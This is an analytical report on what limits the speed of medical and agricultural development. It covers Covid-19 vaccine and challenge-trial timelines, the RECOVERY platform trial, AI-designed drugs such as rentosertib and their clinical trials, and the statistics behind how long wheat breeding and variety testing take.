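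Even if regulators had authorised the vaccine in May, few doses would have been available, because Moderna signed the agreement with its main manufacturing partner only that month. Six months is a more realistic target than two. In a comment on *This was the fastest vaccine rollout ever*, a reader notes that manufacturers delivered 40 million doses of the 1957 flu vaccine within about six months of receiving a virus sample, though that vaccine closely resembled existing ones.

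### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed this for Covid-19 in March 2020. The volunteers would be healthy people aged 20 to 45 who already faced a substantial risk of catching the virus. Researchers would first find a dose that infected most unprotected volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They could then expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to that dose.

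Britain ran the first Covid-19 challenge study, but too late to help develop the first vaccines. The government commissioned it in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The 36 participants, aged 18 to 30, began between 6 March and 8 July 2021, months after the first vaccine authorisations. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that each volunteer received the virus through the nose, spent at least 14 days in quarantine and returned for check-ups over the following year. The study had no vaccine group because its purpose was to establish a safe method and follow the course of infection.

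Two of the 36 volunteers turned out to have antibodies already. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the other 34 developed a sustained infection, mostly with mild symptoms, and that none became seriously ill. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports a second British study, in adults who already had antibodies.

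If human challenge trials had been ready before the pandemic, they could have saved months. At the British infection rate, 50 unvaccinated volunteers would produce about 26 infections. If a vaccine blocked infection as well as Moderna's prevented illness, 50 vaccinated volunteers would produce about two. Such a trial would take about 56 days, with 28 between doses, 14 for immunity to form and about 14 in quarantine. Run after a six-week phase I, it could have shown that Moderna's vaccine worked by late June instead of early November. Moderna would still have had to vaccinate thousands of people and monitor them for side effects, so authorisation would have come around September.

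The main objection to deliberately infecting volunteers is that doctors had no reliable cure for anyone who became seriously ill. Supporters reply that adults may accept a known risk for the benefit of others, and that researchers can keep it low. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* describes extensive health screening and the lowest dose of virus that the laboratory could measure. None of the 34 participants became seriously ill, but this is weak evidence of safety because the true risk could still have been as high as 8%. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on how rarely young adults in general became seriously ill.

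Challenge trials should not be relied on alone, because healthy young volunteers with mild infections cannot show whether a vaccine prevents severe disease in older people. A trial could still have identified which candidates worked at all, and researchers could then have compared antibody levels in young and old recipients. In Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, Morrison, whose organisation 1Day Sooner represents challenge volunteers, attributes the lack of an earlier study to scientific readiness, ethical debate and timing. A laboratory could do most of the preparation for a challenge trial before an outbreak, but it could not prepare the virus itself or determine the right dose.

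### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, the fastest large treatment trial of the pandemic, tested several drugs at once in British hospitals. It was a platform trial, a standing trial in which investigators can add or drop treatments while keeping the same hospitals, rules and data systems. At first, patients received one of four drugs or usual care alone.

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its investigators submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals by 8 June. On 16 June, 98 days after submitting the protocol, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

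That comparison involved 2,104 patients on dexamethasone and 4,321 on usual care, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. The other drugs could share the usual-care group. Four separate trials with usual-care groups that size would have needed more than 17,000 patients for those groups alone. A drawback of sharing was that the first four drugs competed for patients, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*.

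The main outcome was death within 28 days, so each patient's result took four weeks. Investigators shortened the rest of the process. They kept the protocol simple for overworked staff and took much of the data from electronic health records. They also analysed results as they arrived. Eleven days before the dexamethasone result, they had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not work. By February 2022, RECOVERY had tested 14 treatments in adults and enrolled more than 45,000 patients. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* counted about 50 treatment groups added across six platform trials, and more than half of those groups had since stopped.

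### What chronic diseases can borrow

Platform trials could save a lot of time in chronic disease. In the earlier osteoporosis example, one fracture trial took four years, so testing four drugs in succession would take 16. A platform with enough patients could test all four in four years with one placebo group. Simple protocols and linked medical records would also help, since hospitals already record deaths and most broken hips. Companies can review data faster and prepare the next trial before the last one ends, although starting a factory early is riskier when the results are years away.

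The waits for outcomes were short mainly because of the disease itself. Covid-19 spread quickly, and many of the hospital patients it killed died within weeks, whereas chronic diseases often take years to cause a fracture, a stroke or a death. Because of the emergency, governments agreed to pay for doses they might have to throw away, and the FDA could authorise a vaccine on the standard that it "may be effective", which is lower than the one for full approval.

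Two months of follow-up was also easier to defend for a vaccine given twice than for a drug taken every day for years, as the strokes linked to odanacatib showed. Even for vaccines, the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data before full approval. Median follow-up in two trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix was 3.1 and 3.9 years, according to Krause and Gruber.

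## Drugs designed with AI and the trials they still face

Moderna settled its vaccine's design within two days because earlier research had shown which protein to aim for. AI could give other drugs a similar head start. Researchers use AI to choose a target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and to design a compound that acts on it. The drugs then need the same trials as any others.

### Rentosertib

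Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the best-documented case. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico developed the drug. One program ranked possible targets using gene activity in diseased tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for IPF, ranked first. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first compounds bound tightly to the enzyme but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down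 too fast, so the team improved the design. The team took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for the safety studies that precede human trials.

The dates below come from two pieces Insilico wrote for Springer Nature Communities (*Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and *AI Meets IPF*), IntuitionLabs, and Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Dates after September 2026 are Insilico's plans.

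| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Software picks TNIK as the target |
| February 2021 | Insilico names its candidate |
| 2021 | First tests in humans begin |
| June 2023 | Phase IIa starts enrolling patients |
| August 2024 | Last phase IIa patient finishes |
| September 2026 | First phase III patient receives a dose |
| November 2028 | Last phase III patient enrols |
| December 2029 | First phase III results |
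| March 2030 | Application for approval |
| September 2030 | Approval |

Phase I enrolled healthy volunteers, including 78 in one trial. Phase IIa mainly tested safety, in 71 patients at 22 sites in China who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

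That is a promising difference, but 35 patients are too few to measure it well. Combining the two intervals puts the drug's effect between roughly −10 and 250 millilitres, so chance could explain the whole difference. Another 18 patients took the same daily amount in two 30-milligram doses, and GEN reports that they did not improve meaningfully. Serious side effects from treatment were uncommon, according to Drug Discovery and Development, and the most common reasons for stopping were liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

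Insilico then skipped phase IIb, a larger mid-stage trial, and went straight to phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The phase III trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Skipping phase IIb saves time, but it means the company is relying heavily on the results from 18 patients.

### Time saved before the clinic and spent in it

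Insilico Medicine (2026) says it usually takes 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate, so AI saved 12 to 30 months on rentosertib. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If the company keeps to its schedule, approval will come 9 years and 7 months after it named the candidate, and about 11 years after it chose the target. By the company's comparison, AI will have shortened the whole process by 8% to 18%. Designing the drug instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

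Much of the time needed to test Insilico's drug is not spent waiting for biological effects. Treatment lasts 12 weeks in phase IIa and 52 weeks in phase III, or about 15 months in total. The first phase III dose came 25 months after the last phase IIa visit. Enrolling the phase III patients is expected to take another 26 months, at about 12 patients a month. Across the roughly 50 sites Insilico expects to use, that is an average of about one patient per site every four months.

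A shortage of patients probably doesn't explain this pace. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new cases a year per 100,000 Americans. At the same rate, China would have about 95,000 new cases a year, and the trial needs about 150 patients. Many people with the disease would be too ill or unwilling to take part, but more sites and better recruitment could still save a year or more.

### Zasocitinib and the drugs that failed

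Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. In a phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, compared with 14% for an existing drug, Sotyktu. The FDA expects to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

People disagree about whether AI discovered zasocitinib. Two American companies, Nimbus and Schrödinger, started work on it around 2016, using a target that other researchers had already validated. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to free energy perturbation, a method that simulates the forces between atoms to calculate how a small change in a molecule affects how tightly it binds to a protein. These calculations rely on physics instead of patterns learned from data. But Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology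 Times that AI had greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. Zasocitinib does not qualify as "AI-discovered" if the term means that AI chose the target as well as helping with the molecule, though rentosertib does. Zasocitinib will have taken about 11 years to reach the FDA's decision, roughly as long as Insilico plans for rentosertib.

Other drugs got through design quickly and then failed. Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma said they had developed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in less than 12 months, according to Endpoints News' *The second, first AI developed drug enters the clinic*. The drug entered human trials in January 2020, and the companies had dropped it by 2022. IntuitionLabs lists two other failures: BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293, which missed its efficacy endpoints in 2023, and Schrödinger's leukaemia drug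 SGR-2921, which the company halted in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

A 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, well above the usual rate. In phase II, where companies usually first learn whether a drug works, only about 40% had passed, close to the industry average. The phase II sample was small, but the results suggest that AI has been better at designing safe molecules than at finding ones that help patients.

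### Fewer failures or faster trials

In a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the probability of success at different stages of drug development to see where AI could help most. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that raising the probability of success in clinical trials, especially around phase II, had the greatest effect. In an earlier paper, which Szalay cites, Bender and Cortés-Ciriano estimated that cutting the failure rate by 20% at every step, for instance from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project.

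Failures matter so much because companies have to recover what they spend on them from the drugs that succeed. The table illustrates this with round numbers that don't come from the review. The last two columns show how much a 20% improvement in one phase would reduce the total cost of trials per approved drug.

| Phase | Cost per drug tested | Chance of success | Saving from 20% lower cost | Saving from 20% fewer failures |
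|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $20 million | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| II | $50 million | 30% | 7% | 19% |
| III | $200 million | 60% | 8% | 12% |

Cutting phase II failures by 20%, from 70% to 56%, raises the chance of success in that phase from 30% to 44%. Companies then need to put about a third fewer drugs through phases I and II for each one that reaches the market.

Reducing failures can also save more time than speeding up trials. Suppose researchers try one drug after another for a disease, and each phase II trial takes the usual 3.6 years. With a 30% chance of success, they need 3.3 attempts on average, or 12 years. Making every trial 20% faster reduces this to 9.6 years, while cutting the failure rate by 20%, from 70% to 56%, reduces it to 8.2 years. The advantage is smaller when companies test several drugs at once.

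According to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, one analysis found that 51% of phase II failures were due to lack of efficacy. Yet much AI work looks for molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million such molecules, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, argues that finding out which mechanisms cause a disease is harder, and that researchers have not yet measured enough human biology for AI to do it.

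### Could better drugs bring trials down to a year?

Amodei made the one-year prediction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei replied that trials would become much faster as AI got better at designing drugs. Teslo distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the speed of its trial, and objects that researchers who are confident in a drug must still recruit patients, ship vials and wait for the disease to progress. Teslo adds that AI cannot become nearly certain about a drug without far more human data, which come from trials.

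The best argument for Amodei's view is that a drug with a large effect can be tested faster, because its trial needs fewer patients. For a measurement such as lung capacity, the number required falls with the square of the effect. If rentosertib worked twice as well as the designers of its phase III trial assumed, 80 patients would give the same power as 320. At the planned rate, enrolling them would take less than 7 months instead of 26, and the whole trial would take about 19 months instead of 38. Each patient would still take the drug for 52 weeks.

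The effect is even larger in an event-driven trial. A trial of a drug that prevented 80% of fractures would need only about 16 fractures to show that the drug works, compared with 330 for a drug that prevented 30%. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with a 1% yearly risk, those 16 fractures would occur in about three months if the drug worked at once.

Investigators can plan to check the results during a trial and stop early if the effect is large, so they don't need to know its size in advance. But each check adds to the risk of a false positive. Five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise that risk to about 14%, so investigators have to require stronger evidence at each one. Teslo acknowledges early stopping but argues that it is not a general solution to long development times.

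Safety is a bigger obstacle to very small trials. The difference between zasocitinib and Sotyktu was large enough to detect with 90% power using about 83 patients in each group. Takeda's phase III results cover nearly 3,000 patients. If none of 83 treated patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. With no cases among 3,000 treated patients, that limit would fall to about 0.1%. International guidelines also call for at least 100 patients to take a drug for a full year before approval if it is intended for long-term use. The strokes linked to odanacatib show the danger of relying on early success.

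Amodei is therefore most likely to be right about diseases that respond quickly and visibly to treatment, such as psoriasis, acute infections and fast-growing cancers. In psoriasis, 16 weeks were enough to show a difference between two effective drugs. For these diseases, a year is a plausible length for a single large trial, though not for all three phases in a row. IPF is borderline because even a very good drug would need somewhat more than a year under the current trial design.

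Teslo is right about diseases that progress slowly, such as Alzheimer's, and about ageing and preventing illness in healthy people. A drug that only halts a decline cannot show a benefit until untreated patients have got worse. If they decline steadily, the difference between treated and untreated patients is half as large after six months as after twelve, even with a perfect drug, so a six-month trial needs about four times as many patients as a twelve-month one. A drug that reversed the damage could show its effect sooner. Teslo is also right about osteoporosis for now, because a trial that uses bone density as a surrogate still takes 24 months per patient.

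### What simulation can replace

Simulation could shorten trials by replacing some of the patients. A "digital twin" is a prediction of how a participant would fare without the new drug, made by a model trained on the records of earlier patients. The safer way to use one is to keep a randomised placebo group and adjust each patient's result for the prediction. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, then

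patients needed = (1 − r²) × patients needed without predictions.

The trial needs 25% fewer patients if r is 0.5 and about half as many if r is 0.7. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind for phase II and III trials that measure a continuous outcome. If a model achieved an r of 0.5 for IPF, a trial like rentosertib's would need 240 patients instead of 320 and would finish about six months sooner. The correlation may be lower in practice, since Ren and colleagues describe the course of untreated IPF as highly inconsistent.

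Replacing the placebo group entirely would further reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but it is much riskier. Suppose a model predicts that untreated patients will lose 60 millilitres of lung capacity, but they would lose only 20 because care has improved. A useless drug would then appear to preserve 40 millilitres. With a randomised placebo group, both groups receive the improved care, so a poor prediction makes the adjustment less useful without creating a false benefit. Neither kind of twin can reveal an unknown side effect, because the patients in the old records never took the drug.

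Researchers have also found alternatives to some animal tests. Ewart and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs on small devices lined with human liver cells. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that harm human livers and produced no false positives. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others, using such chips and computer models instead. The change could shorten the time before the first human trial, but replacing later animal studies may save no time. Companies usually run two-year rat studies of cancer risk alongside human trials, so those studies are often not on the critical path.

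Models of whole cells are less useful so far. They are meant to predict how a cell will respond when researchers switch off a gene or add a drug, which could help researchers choose better targets. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested several deep-learning models and found that none predicted the effects of altering one or two genes better than very simple methods did. Koller attributes this to a lack of variety in the data, since even datasets of hundreds of millions of cells cover relatively few interventions in few types of cell.

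Biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines, are the clearest case for replacing a human trial. Petrie-Flom Center (2026) notes that laboratories can now compare the copy with the original in such detail that an efficacy trial may add little. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping these trials in many cases. They typically take one to three years, so the reform would remove time spent waiting for biological effects. The trials can be dropped because patients have already taken the original drug. Nobody has such evidence for a new kind of Alzheimer's drug, however convincing its mechanism looks in a model.

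### The FDA's reforms

Most of the FDA's other recent reforms shorten administrative steps. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers that promise companies a decision within one to two months of a final application, instead of the usual ten to twelve, but the vouchers leave the trials unchanged.

Operation TrialBlazer, a broader programme from the US health department, covers several stages of development. Before a first human trial in the United States, a company must submit an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. FDA (2026) describes a website that collects the rules, a contact centre for questions, and clearer guidance on the manufacturing data required for phase I. The agency estimates that the guidance can save companies 6 to 12 months, because some have been producing more data than they need. Part of the saving is laboratory work that companies can skip, but the guidance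 does not shorten the time patients must spend in a trial.

The Expedited IND pilot, which the FDA launched on 15 September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*), also concerns the period before the first human dose. Companies will prepare their applications with experienced research institutions and submit them in parts, so that the FDA can raise problems earlier. The pilot removes paperwork and delays caused by incomplete applications. Teslo favours going further by copying Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that trial sites there can start about twice as fast as in the United States.

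Starting Phase I and II trials sooner could matter more than the months saved on one drug, because these trials are the main source of the human data that Teslo says AI needs, and getting it earlier shortens each learning cycle. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), an essay from inside Nimbus, similarly argues that what matters is how quickly a team gets from a question to a decision based on evidence.

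In a real-time trial, the regulator sees results as they come in instead of waiting for a finished report, which removes administrative delays at the end of a trial and between phases. On rentosertib's schedule, the last patient should finish treatment in November 2029 and approval should follow ten months later, so faster reporting and review could save at most ten months. Regulators and companies could save more time by shortening the 25-month gap between phases IIa and III, if they can agree on the next trial while the current one is still running. Neither change would shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

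## A new wheat variety

A new wheat variety takes about as long to develop as a drug. BDP, the German plant breeders' association, puts the time from the first cross to a finished variety at 12 to 15 years. Breeders spend some of that time growing one generation after another, and much of the rest testing how the candidates perform in different weather.

### From first cross to release

A breeder begins by crossing two parents, such as a high-yielding wheat and one that resists a disease. Where the parents have different versions of a gene, the first generation of offspring, F1, carries both. Wheat normally pollinates itself, and each generation of self-pollination halves the share of these genes that still have two versions, from 100% in F1 to 50% in F2 and about 6% in F5. Until that share is small, a plant's seeds differ from one another, and farmers would not get the crop the breeder tested.

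The schedule below comes from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed*. It applies to winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn and harvest the following summer.

| Year | Work | What the breeders keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make 600 to 900 crosses in a greenhouse | F1 seed |
| 2 | Grow the F1 plants in a greenhouse or in Arizona | F2 seed |
| 3–4 | Grow F2 and F3 plants at a site with severe winters and infect them with stem rust | 45,000 heads of grain |
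| 5 | Sow each head in its own row | 1,500 to 1,800 lines |
| 6 | Grow each line in a plot at one place | 285 lines |
| 7 | Compare yields at seven places | About 56 lines |
| 8 | Compare yields at eight places | About 25 lines |
| 9–11 | Repeat the trials and start multiplying seed | About 5 lines |
| 12 | Repeat the trials once more | One new variety |

Breeders spend the first five years mainly on producing lines that breed true, and the last seven on comparing them. By Amdahl's law, producing such lines instantly would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

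Multiplying seed also takes several harvests, because each crop supplies the seed for the next. If farmers sow 120 kilograms per hectare and harvest 7.5 tonnes, about the German average, each harvest multiplies the seed about 62 times. Starting from 100 kilograms, three harvests give about 24,000 tonnes, enough to sow some 200,000 hectares, or 7% of Germany's wheat area. Spending more money could not produce that much seed in one harvest. But Nebraska's breeders start multiplying seed in year 11, while the last trials are still running, so part of this work does not lengthen the overall schedule.

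### Official trials in Germany

American breeders can release a wheat variety based on their own trials, but European breeders must first get it onto an official list. *Only the best varieties get tested in RL trials* (Gosling, 2024) describes the two tests that Britain requires, and Germany's are similar. One checks that the variety is distinct from others, uniform from plant to plant and stable across generations. The other assesses its "value for cultivation and use", which includes yield, disease resistance and quality.

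More than 100 winter wheats enter Germany's official trials each year (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016, *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality*). The trials last three years and use up to 30 sites, with two or three plots of each wheat at each site. *Effects of systematic data reduction on trend estimation from German registration trials* (Hartung, Laidig and Piepho, 2023) covers the records for 1983 to 2016. In that period, the Federal Plant Variety Office dropped 55% of candidates after the first season and another 21% after the second, and it registered about half of the rest.

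Some varieties now get through testing faster. LLH (2026), the farm agency of the state of Hesse, describes a national test that takes two or three years and an EU alternative that takes two. State trials then show which of the promising varieties suit local conditions, and farmers usually wait about two more years for those results. According to LLH (2025), two years of data show only a tendency. The agency considers that enough to suggest that farmers try a variety, but considers three years necessary for a reliable verdict on yield.

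Laidig and colleagues found that about 9% of candidates eventually covered more than a tenth of Germany's wheat area, taking about eight years from their first official trial to reach that share. If official trials take up three of BDP's 12 to 15 years, a successful variety reaches that share 17 to 20 years after the first cross.

Abolishing the official trials would probably not save three years, because someone would still have to do much of the testing. Nebraska's breeders face no such requirement and still spend at least 12 years on a variety. In Britain, where SASA's *Cereals National Listing* gives a minimum of two years for both tests, about 50 new winter wheats pass each year. Most are no better than what farmers already have, so the industry runs its own further trials. A recommendation draws on more than 80 yield trials per candidate, according to AHDB's *How a vast data set guides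 variety recommendations*.

### The breeder's equation

A breeding programme starts new crosses every year, so it can release a variety every year even though each one takes 12. The long wait does more harm by slowing the learning cycle, since breeders want to use their best new lines as parents of the next generation. The breeder's equation shows how much this matters:

gain per year = i r s_A / L.

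Here i is the selection intensity, how far the chosen plants are above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the breeder's estimate of a plant's genetic value and its true value. The genetic spread, s_A, is the standard deviation of the values that parents pass on to their offspring. The generation length, L, is the number of years from one round of crosses to the next.

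If a breeder keeps the best tenth of the candidates, the selection intensity i is about 1.75. With an accuracy of 0.8, a genetic spread of 0.36 tonnes per hectare (roughly the spread among German candidates) and ten years per round, the gain is about 0.05 tonnes per hectare per year. Hartung and colleagues measured a genetic gain of 0.056 in the German trials.

A breeder who kept the best plant in a thousand instead of the best in ten would need 100 times as many candidates to choose the same number of parents, but the selection intensity, i, would less than double, from 1.75 to 3.37. Halving the length of the breeding cycle, L, doubles the yearly gain if nothing else changes.

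Doubled haploids shorten L by removing the generations of self-pollination. Technicians grow a plant from a cell with only one set of chromosomes, such as a pollen precursor, and then double the set. Both copies of every gene are now identical, so the line breeds true after one generation, according to *Züchtung im Wandel*, a brochure from Germany's research ministry (BMFTR). The method can also improve r, because the lines don't change while breeders test them.

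Speed breeding shortens each generation without reducing the number of generations. Watson and colleagues developed the standard method in 2018. They grew plants under about 22 hours of light a day at controlled temperatures, which made the plants flower and set seed early. *Next-Generation Breeding Strategies for Climate-Ready Crops* reports that this gives six generations of wheat a year, compared with one or two per season in conventional breeding. *Role of Genetics, Genomics, and Breeding Approaches to Combat Stripe Rust* gives the same figure for spring and durum wheat. Winter wheat is slower because it needs weeks of cold before it will flower.

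Genomic selection lets breeders choose parents before anyone has measured their yield. They grow a "training population" in the field and fit a model that links differences in DNA to differences in yield. They can then predict a seedling's value from its DNA and cross the best seedlings as soon as they flower. This shortens L greatly but usually lowers r. In the example above, cutting L from ten years to one while r fell from 0.8 to 0.3 would raise the gain to 0.19 tonnes per hectare per year, nearly four times as much. The advantage shrinks over time because crossing breaks up the DNA patterns that the model relies on, and breeders must run new field trials to restore its accuracy.

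### How much faster breeding has gone

In *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat*, Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) tested genomic selection at CIMMYT, an international wheat and maize research centre in Mexico. They trained their model on 1,609 lines and crossed 60 of the highest-yielding. They tested the offspring's DNA, crossed the best 26, and then did the same with the next generation. Finally, they produced true-breeding lines from each round and grew them for two seasons beside 17 of the original parents. The table gives average yields in tonnes per hectare.

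| Lines | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | Both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parents | 6.11 | 7.65 | 6.88 |
| First round of crosses | 7.58 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Second round | 7.60 | 7.45 | 7.52 |
| Third round | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7.73 |

Over both seasons, yield rose by 12.3%. But the first season alone would have put the gain at 27%, and the second at 1%.

The experiment took five years, so the gain of 0.85 tonnes per hectare comes to 0.17 a year. (The paper prints 0.187, but its own formula gives 0.168.) Conventional breeding at the same research station had gained at most 0.035 a year over five decades, although a study of CIMMYT's international trials found gains of up to 0.10 a year over eight years.

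This comparison probably overstates the benefit of genomic selection. More than half the gain came between the original parents and the first round, and the breeders had chosen those parents by their yield in the field. They used DNA predictions to choose the parents of the second and third rounds, which together added 0.31 tonnes. That is about 0.16 tonnes per round, the average gain the model had predicted. Three rounds at that rate in five years would give 0.09 tonnes a year, which is good but no better than the best figure from the international trials.

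Practical problems also slowed the work. The team had planned to finish in three and a half years but had to repeat two rounds. It grew three or four generations a year rather than six, because it needed the DNA results before the plants flowered. It also had to sow the parent plants on two or three dates so that those chosen for crossing would flower together, and potted plants often produced too little seed. Better organisation could remove some of these delays.

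Evidence from ordinary breeding programmes is harder to interpret. *The effect of selection on allele frequencies and diversity in wheat* reports that average yield in an Ohio programme rose by 0.14 tonnes per hectare with each stage of selection. But the breeders used field trials throughout and added genomic selection only for later groups, so the figure does not isolate the effect of genomic selection. *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions* notes that the effect on yearly gains is harder to establish in crops than in dairy cattle. In a simulation reported in *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance*, combining genomic selection with speed breeding produced faster progress against the fungal disease than genomic selection alone, but the simulation left out differences in how wheats respond to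 their environments.

### Why more fields cannot replace more years

Those different responses are why yield trials take years. One wheat may do best across a whole region in a dry spring, and another in a wet one. *Introgression of rye chromosome arm 1RS enhances climate resilience* describes a trial of German winter wheats in 2021 and 2022, years with contrasting rainfall. The researchers picked the top-yielding tenth each year, about 30 lines, and only four lines were in both groups, compared with about three expected by chance. Plot error and local conditions probably explain part of the turnover, but a breeder who had kept only the first year's top tenth would have discarded most of the second year's.

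If breeders test a variety for y years at l places, with r plots at each place, the error variance of its average yield is

V_GY/y + V_GL/l + V_GLY/(yl) + V_e/(ylr).

Here r is a number of plots, not an accuracy. V_GY measures how differently varieties respond to a year's weather across the whole region, and V_GL measures how differently they respond to places. V_GLY covers responses to conditions specific to one place in one year, such as a local hailstorm, and V_e is the error of a single plot. Adding places reduces every term except the V_GY term, which falls only with more years.

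Suppose the variances are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, in that order, with two plots at each place. One year at ten places gives an error variance of 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.14. Going to 100 places uses ten times as many plots and lowers it only to 0.104, while a second year at the original ten places lowers it to 0.075. A one-year trial cannot get below 0.10, however many places it uses, because all plots sown in the same autumn share the same year.

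Hartung and colleagues' analysis of records from 1,622 trials gives real values for German winter wheat. The variances are 0.032 for V_GY, 0.023 for V_GL, 0.096 for V_GLY and 0.094 for error, all in tonnes squared per hectare squared. The error variance already applies to the average of a trial's plots, so it does not need dividing by the number of plots. The final column uses their estimate of the genetic variance, 0.133, to calculate the accuracy for the breeder's equation.

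| Trial | Error variance, example | Error variance, Germany | Accuracy, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, 10 places | 0.140 | 0.053 | 0.85 |
| 1 year, 100 places | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.89 |
| 2 years, 10 places | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.91 |
| 3 years, 10 places | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.93 |

Testing for two years at ten places still beats testing for one year at 100, though by less than in the example. One season is often enough for choosing parents. A second season raises accuracy by about 8%, but if it lengthens the breeding cycle from five years to six, the gain per year falls.

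Choosing a variety for release is harder, because the remaining candidates are all good and differ little. With one season's data, the difference between two varieties has a standard error of at least 0.25 tonnes per hectare, however many sites the breeder tests them at. That is more than four years of genetic progress at the German rate. A wrong recommendation also affects every farm that follows it, whereas a wrong choice of parent wastes only one of the breeder's hundreds of crosses.

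### Predicting seasons that have not happened

Breeders cannot grow next year's crop now, but they might be able to calculate how it would turn out. One approach is to model how each variety responds to heat, rain and day length, and then run the model on decades of weather records. The German project DRIVE is working towards this by combining genetic, weather and yield data from several breeding programmes. BMFTR says that AI models trained on the data are meant to predict how different wheats will respond to present and future conditions. DRIVE also uses the PhenoSphere, an indoor facility that can reproduce the climate expected in later decades. The brochure describes these aims but gives no results.

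With the German variances, such a model would have to predict about 80% of V_GY to make one season at ten places as informative as two seasons. With 100 places it would need to predict only about 20%, because V_GY then accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. A mediocre weather model could therefore save a year, but only if the breeder paid for far more plots.

CIMMYT's experiment shows how hard it is to predict wheat yields in a single season. The DNA model, trained on earlier field data, implied that the third round would outyield the original parents by 0.49 tonnes per hectare. The actual difference was 1.62 tonnes in one season and 0.08 in the other. The model contained no weather data, so one that included it might predict better. But a model can learn how drought affects a new wheat only from data on that wheat or its relatives growing in drought.

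Breeders could also run trials in both hemispheres and see two seasons' weather in a year. This would halve the wait if varieties ranked the same way in Chile as in Germany, but day length, soils and diseases differ. If a variety does worse specifically in German conditions, more seasons in Chile would not reveal it. Fields in the other hemisphere are more dependable for multiplying seed or growing an extra generation, since neither depends on how the varieties rank.

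### Gene-edited wheat and the new EU rules

Gene editing can save time when a breeder wants to add one known trait to a wheat that is already good. A British breeder told the farming magazine CPM that a new trait normally takes a couple of years to cross into the company's best lines, then seven or eight years of development before official trials. Editing could put the trait directly into a top line and avoid much of that work. Editing helps less with yield, which depends on many genes with small effects, so a breeder who wants a higher-yielding combination still has to look for it in the field.

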